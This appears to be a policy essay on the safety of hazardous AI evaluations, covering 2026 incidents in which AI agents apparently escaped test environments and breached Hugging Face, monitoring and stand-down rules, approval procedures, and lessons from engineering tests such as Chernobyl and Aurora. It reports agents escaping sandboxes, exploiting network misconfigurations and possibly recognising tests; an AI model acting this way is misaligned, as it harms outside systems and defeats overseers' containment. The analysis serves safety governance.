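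Before the real test, the partner must confirm that the challenge is solvable in principle. The prompt must list the permitted targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. During the test, a monitor given these limits must check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

AISI committed to similar changes before resuming its highest-risk evaluations, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported the work. AISI reported on 1 October that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. It describes this work as the first phase and expects to do more.

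Monitors differ in how quickly they can intervene. Anthropic's classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs. OpenAI's system looks for warning patterns in a model's internal activity, has other models examine that model's reasoning and actions, and then alerts a person. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through this system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

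That result is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. A training run in September provides better evidence. A model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Eighteen minutes would have been quick enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but might not be for every harm, since the software Mythos 5 published reached 15 systems in about an hour. Blocking actions that can't be undone is much safer than flagging them afterwards.

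A stopping rule is useful only if the agent stops. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The drill should include agents working as a group, because when 1,200 agents share a message board, ending one run may leave its accounts, files and instructions available to the rest.

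Taking agents offline makes tests less realistic, and the other rules also lose some information. If a monitor ends a run at the first forbidden action, the evaluator doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded by permitted means. A prompt that forbids attacks on outsiders makes it harder to see how the model would behave without that instruction. Evaluators can study that behavior in simulated replications, where they don't have to rely on a stranger to reject the code.

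Configuration errors still happen. In AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, a faulty router setting created a shortcut, but it was inside the simulated network, so the error did not expose any outsiders. Good containment should limit the effects of errors in roughly this way, since nobody can promise an error-free set-up.

### Who has to approve a hazardous test

An outside partner that wants to test an unreleased Claude model with internet access must first decide with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. Anthropic can enforce this rule because it controls access to the model.

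AISI now requires a justification for internet access, but it still makes the decision itself. It says it has also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. Its published reason for allowing any access is that the tests need to be realistic.

Anthropic asks whether evaluators could stop a run that went wrong, while AISI asks whether they need internet access at all. An approval procedure should cover both questions, because a team could satisfy either condition and still run a bad test. In July, AISI had a real reason to use internet access but no adequate way to stop the agents. Connecting a well-monitored test to the internet when it doesn't need access exposes outsiders to unnecessary risk.

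Evaluators should also know which tests need approval. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* offers a workable criterion because it defines higher-risk testing by facts about the set-up, such as network access and disabled safeguards. Evaluators can check these without estimating how likely an accident is. A rule that covered only tests with high expected harm would have missed the name-collision case, since everyone involved thought the machine was offline.

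Nobody outside the testing organisations has to approve any of this. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute wants to contribute to industry-wide standards, not to mandate requirements. The EU's AI Act does require a national authority to approve the plan for some real-world tests, but those tests involve products such as recruitment systems. It would be odd to require outside approval for those tests but not for attack exercises on the open internet.

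Governments can also stop a test by restricting access to the model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI confirmed in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. This in effect gives the US government a veto over who tests a model, but it has no obvious connection to how safely they would test it. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said his government would develop procedures to follow after incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected.

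Independent review has also mostly come after the incidents. METR documented the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and by early October it was investigating Anthropic's incidents. AISI has said it intends to have METR review its own incidents. METR reads transcripts, interviews staff and studies the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, all of which requires the cooperation of the organisation under review.

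Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they could raise objections before a test. The arrangement is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They have a point, because someone who may have to tell a client to cancel a test shouldn't also depend on that client for other work.

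All of these arrangements assume that a developer controls the model. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If that happens, anyone could download one, remove its safeguards and connect it to the internet in the name of testing, and no company would be able to check whether the task is solvable or who is monitoring the test.

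## How the justification differs between physical engineering and software

Engineers had to decide when to run damaging tests long before anyone tested AI agents. They crash cars with dummies in the seats and break the wings of one airliner to learn about others of the same model. The US tested nuclear weapons by exploding them until 1992. AI evaluators could copy engineers' rules for when to run such tests, but those rules depend on facts about cars, wings and bombs that are only partly true of software.

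### Why engineers avoid damaging tests

A destructive test strains an item until it breaks, so nobody can use it afterwards. A manufacturer can't sell a fuse it has blown to check that it works, so it tests a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. If 50 fuses from a batch all work, the 95% upper confidence limit on the batch's failure rate is still almost 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 fuses with no failures. Fuses are cheap enough for this, but an aircraft maker usually breaks only one airframe of each type.

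Some tests also release energy or material that nobody can recover. Fallout from a nuclear explosion, for example, spreads with the wind. By contrast, when a 1,500 kg car hits a wall in a laboratory at 56 km/h, the crumpling metal absorbs nearly all of its kinetic energy of about 180 kilojoules.

Engineers still run destructive tests when the test object is expendable and they can keep the effects on site. In 1954 Argonne National Laboratory deliberately destroyed a small experimental reactor, BORAX-I, in the Idaho desert to see what a sudden surge of power would do to it.

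### Why engineers can trust their surrogates

A scaling law relates a result on a small model to the result at full size. In the 1870s the British engineer William Froude used one to predict the force needed to push a ship through water. A model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship if its speed, divided by the square root of its length, is the same as the ship's. A model at one-sixteenth scale therefore has to travel at a quarter of the ship's speed, and the force needed to make waves is 16³, or 4,096, times larger for the ship. Friction follows a different rule, so Froude estimated it separately. He then had a warship, HMS Greyhound, towed through the sea and measured the pull, which agreed well with his prediction.

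Safety margins make it less important for the surrogate to be exact. Aviation rules require an airliner's wing to hold 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. When Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe in 2006, they broke at about 1.45 times that load, slightly less than the company had calculated. Airbus added about 30 kg of reinforcement, but even without it the wing could carry far more than the greatest load expected in service.

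Crash dummies depend on both ideas. Researchers first measured how human bodies respond to impacts, using corpses and volunteers. The best-known volunteer, US Air Force doctor John Stapp, endured about 46 times the force of gravity when his rocket sled stopped in 1954. Engineers then built dummies whose heads, necks and chests respond similarly, and fitted them with sensors. To judge the risk to the head, they convert its acceleration into a score called the head injury criterion. If the acceleration is constant, the score is T × A^2.5, where T is the duration in seconds and A is the acceleration in multiples of gravity (g). A 15-millisecond impact scores about 420 at 60 g and about 860 at 80 g. The US limit for an adult male dummy is 700, so only the first would pass.

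A crash-test dummy is a good surrogate only for people with similar bodies. Manufacturers long relied mainly on a dummy the size of an average man, and the usual small female dummy was largely a scaled-down version of it. Belted women have had a higher risk of serious injury than belted men in comparable frontal crashes. The dummies' design can't explain all of that difference, but the difference is still a good reason to check a surrogate separately for each group.

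Engineers can learn a lot about nuclear weapons without exploding them. The US carried out more than 1,000 nuclear explosions before it stopped, and weapons laboratories now check their computer simulations against those records and against new experiments. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium in an arrangement that can't sustain a chain reaction. In other experiments, they study a single part of the physics. Physics Today's *Atlas Lugged from Los Alamos to Nevada* describes a $43.5 million machine that sends up to 30 million amperes through a metal cylinder the size of a tuna can. The magnetic field crushes the cylinder so that scientists can study how metals deform and fail under high pressure.

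The laboratories compare a weapon's margin with the uncertainty in their predictions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one stage has to deliver at least 10 units of energy to set off the next, and the simulation predicts 14, give or take 2. The margin is 4 and the uncertainty is 2, so the ratio is 2. If the ratio fell towards 1, the laboratory would have to reduce the uncertainty or change the weapon.

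In all these examples, the surrogate is trustworthy because someone has already done direct tests. Froude towed the warship, Stapp rode the sled and the US exploded the bombs. AI evaluators who want to replace hazardous tests have very few direct test results to calibrate against, so they can't assume their surrogates are as reliable as engineers' surrogates.

### Castle Bravo and Chernobyl

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the US detonated a new thermonuclear design at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the weapon's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra material for the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died about six months later.

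The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with roughly the cube root of the yield, so an explosion 2.5 times as powerful as planned reaches only about 1.36 times as far. A generous exclusion zone could have allowed for that error, but not for the fallout, which depended on the wind as well as the yield. Predictions for new designs could also be much too high. Five weeks later, the US tested another design, Castle Koon, which yielded 0.11 megatons when its designers had expected 1.

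The Chernobyl test of 26 April 1986 was meant to show whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the reactor's cooling pumps. If the station lost its outside electricity supply, the pumps would need another source for roughly a minute until the diesel generators reached full power. Engineers planned to run the test with the reactor at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, compared with its normal 3,200. During preparations the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to about 200, but they ran the test anyway.

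The reactor was unstable at low power. About 40 seconds after the test began, the operators started an emergency shutdown, but a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reaction. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year.

A turbine slows down the same way whether or not the reactor is running, so the engineers did not need a live reactor to answer their question. The managers treated the test as an electrical matter and did not properly review its effect on the reactor. AI evaluators make a similar mistake when they consider only what a test is meant to measure and overlook the other systems the test is connected to.

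Physical systems can also behave abruptly. Castle Bravo used a fuel whose behaviour nobody had checked at full scale, and the Chernobyl operators ran their test far below the planned power. Scaling laws and margins work best within the range engineers have already measured.

### Breaking software costs almost nothing

Most of the objections to destructive testing disappear when the thing being tested is a program. A crash doesn't use up the program, because the tester still has the file, and restoring a saved copy of the machine undoes the damage. Testers can repeat this thousands of times overnight. In 1990, researchers at the University of Wisconsin reported that feeding random characters to the standard Unix programs crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of them. A car maker has to pay for every car it wrecks in testing, but the researchers only had to restart the programs.

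Some organisations go further and require tests on the live system. In 2012, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US government buildings and purchasing, changed its rules to require that penetration tests (simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission) be run on production systems. According to GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022), the change was meant to make the tests reflect the real system's risks. Testers can copy a program exactly, but a development copy of the whole system may have different settings, data and connections, any of which an intruder could exploit.

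Software tests can do serious damage, as physical tests can, when the program can reach computers that the tester doesn't control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the early internet. It copied itself much more often than he had intended and disrupted perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Deleting his own copy would not have removed the others.

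### Why software surrogates are weaker

If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold 15. This is interpolation, and it works because the beam's behaviour changes gradually. If the beam sags by at most 2 millimetres for each extra tonne, and the engineer tests it every 10 tonnes, every load in between is within 5 tonnes of a tested one, so its sag differs from the nearest measurement by at most 10 millimetres. In general, the largest possible error is L × d / 2, where L is the steepest rate of change and d is the distance between tests.

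Programs usually have no useful value of L. A program may handle every number up to 32,767 correctly and fail at 32,768, because the larger number doesn't fit in the space the programmer set aside for it. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed in this way on its first flight in June 1996. Its navigation software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. One value became too large, the navigation computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Engineers had simulated the flight beforehand, but the surrogate left out the part that failed because it used a simulated navigation unit instead of the real one.

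Testing every input is rarely possible either. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The failure of interpolation helps explain why *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) counted methods of testing software's reliability among the most controversial issues in high technology.

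Programmers, unlike bridge builders, can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input. This works best for small programs with precise requirements. Nobody has a precise specification of "does not help a bad actor", so proof is of little use for most questions red teams ask about language models.

Language models do have one scaling law. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so they can forecast it from smaller models. But that forecast is little help in predicting whether the next model will be able to break into a network. A change of scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo many times better at exploiting software flaws without changing the model. An evaluator who has tested a model with two sets of tools can't assume that its behaviour with a third will fall in between.

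### When software controls machinery

Factories, pipelines and power stations use industrial control systems, which are computers that open valves, start motors and move equipment. These systems combine software that is easy to copy with machinery that isn't. Security specialists often call the combination operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from ordinary information technology (IT).

Even a routine check can disturb this machinery. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) describes three cases, two of which involved a ping sweep, a scan that checks every address on a network for a device. During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm that had been in standby swung through about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach. Another sweep, meant only to make an inventory, froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon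 wafers. In the third case, consultants hired to test a gas utility's office network strayed into a connected part that controlled the pipelines, and the utility couldn't send gas for four hours.

None of the testers was trying to break anything. Duggan explains that control systems stay in use much longer than office computers, so their processors are often slow and easily overloaded. The systems also handle a narrow range of messages in normal use, so sloppy programming may go unnoticed until a scanner sends something unusual. An office computer that freezes can usually be restarted with little harm, but restarting a controller doesn't recover gas already lost from a pipeline.

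Duggan advises testers to get the same information without sending messages to a working control system. They can read the records that network equipment already keeps, listen to existing traffic, or follow the cables by hand. If they need to scan for weaknesses, they should scan a duplicate. The plant's operators should know when any test is running and be ready to take manual control.

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards agency NIST, similarly suggests testing a replicated, virtual or simulated system. If the test has to use production equipment, the owner may need to take it offline first, preferably during a planned outage. The guide also drops its requirement for independent penetration testers on the most critical systems, because people with the right expertise can be hard to find. In AI testing, too,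 an outside evaluator who doesn't understand the equipment may add hazards that outweigh the benefit of independence.

For computer systems in general, NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) suggests excluding tests that are known to take systems out of service. It acknowledges the drawback, which is that attackers will use any technique they like. It also warns that experienced testers can reduce the risk of damage but never eliminate it. Neither of the two NIST guides forbids testing. Both set limits based on what would happen if the system stopped.

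Engineers also build test beds to regain some of the lost realism. NIST's cybersecurity centre planned to use a work cell, which imitates a typical production process, to study how manufacturers recover from attacks (NCCoE, 2022). NIST's draft guide *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026) builds on attack scenarios developed with industry and concentrates on restoring operations, because even layered defences can't remove every risk. The program described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Cyber and Physical Security* combines simulated, emulated and physical equipment, depending on how realistic the test has to be. Testing an identical controller on a bench should reliably show whether a strange message makes it freeze, but finding out whether the freeze would wreck a turbine requires a good model of the turbine or a real one that can be sacrificed.

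### A generator bought to be destroyed

In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory deliberately sacrificed a generator in a test called Aurora. They used computer commands to put it under repeated mechanical stress, which eventually damaged it, as a summary by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, confirms. Slashdot's *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator*, quoting Wired, reports that the researchers bought the generator for $300,000 from an oil field in Alaska and moved it to an 890-square-mile test site with its own power grid. The audience was a mile away.

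The Aurora team dealt with the usual objections to a destructive test, since they owned the generator, could spare it, and kept the effects on their own land. But containing the effects also limited what the test could show. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* explains that the researchers attacked from only one point, beside the generator, to protect the rest of the test grid. A real attacker would have no reason to protect the grid, so the loss of one generator was a minimum estimate of the possible damage.

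The test's finding was itself hazardous. When CNN reported on the test in September 2007, it withheld certain details at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. Waltman's *Aurora* recounts that the department later released a video and 840 pages of documents about the test to someone who had asked for files on an unrelated series of cyberattacks with a similar name. A fence around the test site was enough to contain the flying metal, but containing the information depended for years afterwards on the department handling its records correctly.

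Aurora was well worth its $300,000 cost if the result persuaded utilities to protect their generators, but Control Global complained that very few had done so.

Engineers at Idaho have continued to run tests on both real generators and simulated ones. A Department of Energy document on later generator tests calls for barrier walls based on an analysis of possible explosions. It also provides for hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect a real controller to a simulated machine. Researchers can repeat those tests many times and save the real generators for questions the simulation can't settle.

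### Where AI systems fit

An AI model is software, but evaluators may connect it to people, outside computers or a mechanical body. The table compares the usual situation for each type of system.

| | Physical machine | Ordinary software | Industrial control system | Chatbot | Agent with internet access | AI-controlled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Slow and expensive | Almost free | Cheap for the program, expensive for the plant | Almost free | Almost free for the model, impossible for the whole internet | Cheap for the model, expensive for the body |
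| Reset | Repair or replace | Restore a saved copy | Program only | Model only; readers remember | Model only; outsiders' systems stay changed | Model only; injuries and damage remain |
| Reach of effects | As far as its energy and materials travel | Test computer, if isolated | Plant and its customers | People who see the output | Any person or system it can contact | People and objects nearby |
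| Persistence of outputs | Debris or contamination | Testers can delete them | Spoiled goods, lost service | Dangerous text may spread | Messages, accounts and stolen data may remain | Physical changes remain |
| Validity of surrogates | Often high within the measured range | Exact copies, but poor interpolation | Good for the controller, less certain for the plant | Poor interpolation between prompts | Lower, since outsiders are hard to simulate | Good for movement, weaker for decisions |
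| Adapts to the test | Rarely | Only if programmed to | Rarely | May recognise it | May recognise it | May recognise it |

Systems outside AI rarely change their behaviour when tested, but Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the standard emissions test and pollute less during it. In 2015 US regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory test was a cheap, repeatable surrogate, but it missed the excess emissions, which researchers found by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, which makes this kind of failure harder to rule out.

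The traditional reasons against destructive testing are weak for a chatbot. An evaluator can send it 100,000 hostile prompts without damaging it or anything around it, and each prompt costs little. The evaluator also has less need for a stand-in, because they can usually test the product itself. The remaining reasons to replace or exclude a prompt are that the output could help someone build a weapon, include images that are illegal to make, or distress the tester. An evaluator who excludes prompts merely because the chatbot might fail badly loses useful information.

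Testing an agent with internet access is closer to the gas pipeline case. The evaluator can restore the agent but not a stranger's database, just as the consultants could restart their scanner but not the customers' gas supply. The engineers' rule against hazardous tests on live systems therefore also applies here. It may even be stricter, because a factory owner can agree to a test and schedule it for a quiet weekend, while an evaluator can't get permission from everyone who owns a system on the internet or take the internet offline.

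Engineers' confidence in replicas doesn't carry over as well to AI agents. A duplicate controller contains the same faulty code as the original, so it should behave the same way on a test bench. A simulated internet leaves out most of the people and systems that an agent might meet, and the agent may notice the simulation and behave differently. Evaluators of agents therefore have an unusually strong reason to use surrogates, but the surrogates available to them are unusually weak. They should probably put more effort than engineers do into checking the replica, and treat a good result from it as weaker evidence.

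All of the physical objections apply again to a robot, since it can injure someone and its body is expensive. But engineers can also limit a robot physically, which contains it better than an instruction to be careful. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. An arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kg has 20 joules at 2 metres per second and 1.25 joules at 0.5 metres per second. Instrumented dummies can measure whether an impact at that speed would hurt anyone, and the result doesn't depend on why the robot moved.

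Limits on speed and force can't prevent every harm, because a slow, gentle robot can still hand a patient the wrong medicine. Evaluators would have to test that decision as they test software, by trying many different situations and having little confidence that the results hold for situations in between. They could use harmless pills and an actor as the patient, so testing with real medicine would add little information relative to its hazard. A robot test should therefore assess how hard the robot can hit someone separately from what it will choose to do. Engineers can rely on physical surrogates for the first question, but the second needs much broader testing.

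### Does isolation make an agent ordinary software again?

A supporter of more testing could object that internet access is a choice. If evaluators put an agent on a sealed network, they can copy it, let it destroy everything within reach, and restore the network for the next run. On this view, the comparison with pipelines and reactors is misleading because an agent, unlike them, can be disconnected from the physical world.

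This is largely right about cost and harm. An evaluator with a well-sealed network doesn't need to limit test runs the way an aircraft maker limits the number of wings it tests, and has no good reason to exclude a cyber test there because it is "destructive". Good isolation also lets evaluators test much more aggressive behaviour than they could permit on a live system.

But the isolation has to work, and the 2026 incidents showed that evaluators have sometimes wrongly believed it did. Unlike an ordinary program that crashes, a capable agent might look for a way out of its test machine. Isolation also doesn't remove the information hazards.

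Malicious software is a better comparison. Security researchers routinely run viruses on isolated machines to see what they do, then wipe the machines. Some viruses check for signs of an isolated machine and stay inactive if they find any, so a virus that does nothing in isolation may still be harmful. Researchers respond by making the machines more realistic and studying the code directly, not by releasing the virus on the internet. Evaluators can similarly run an isolated AI agent as often as they like, but they should treat damage as stronger evidence of danger than a lack of damage is of safety.
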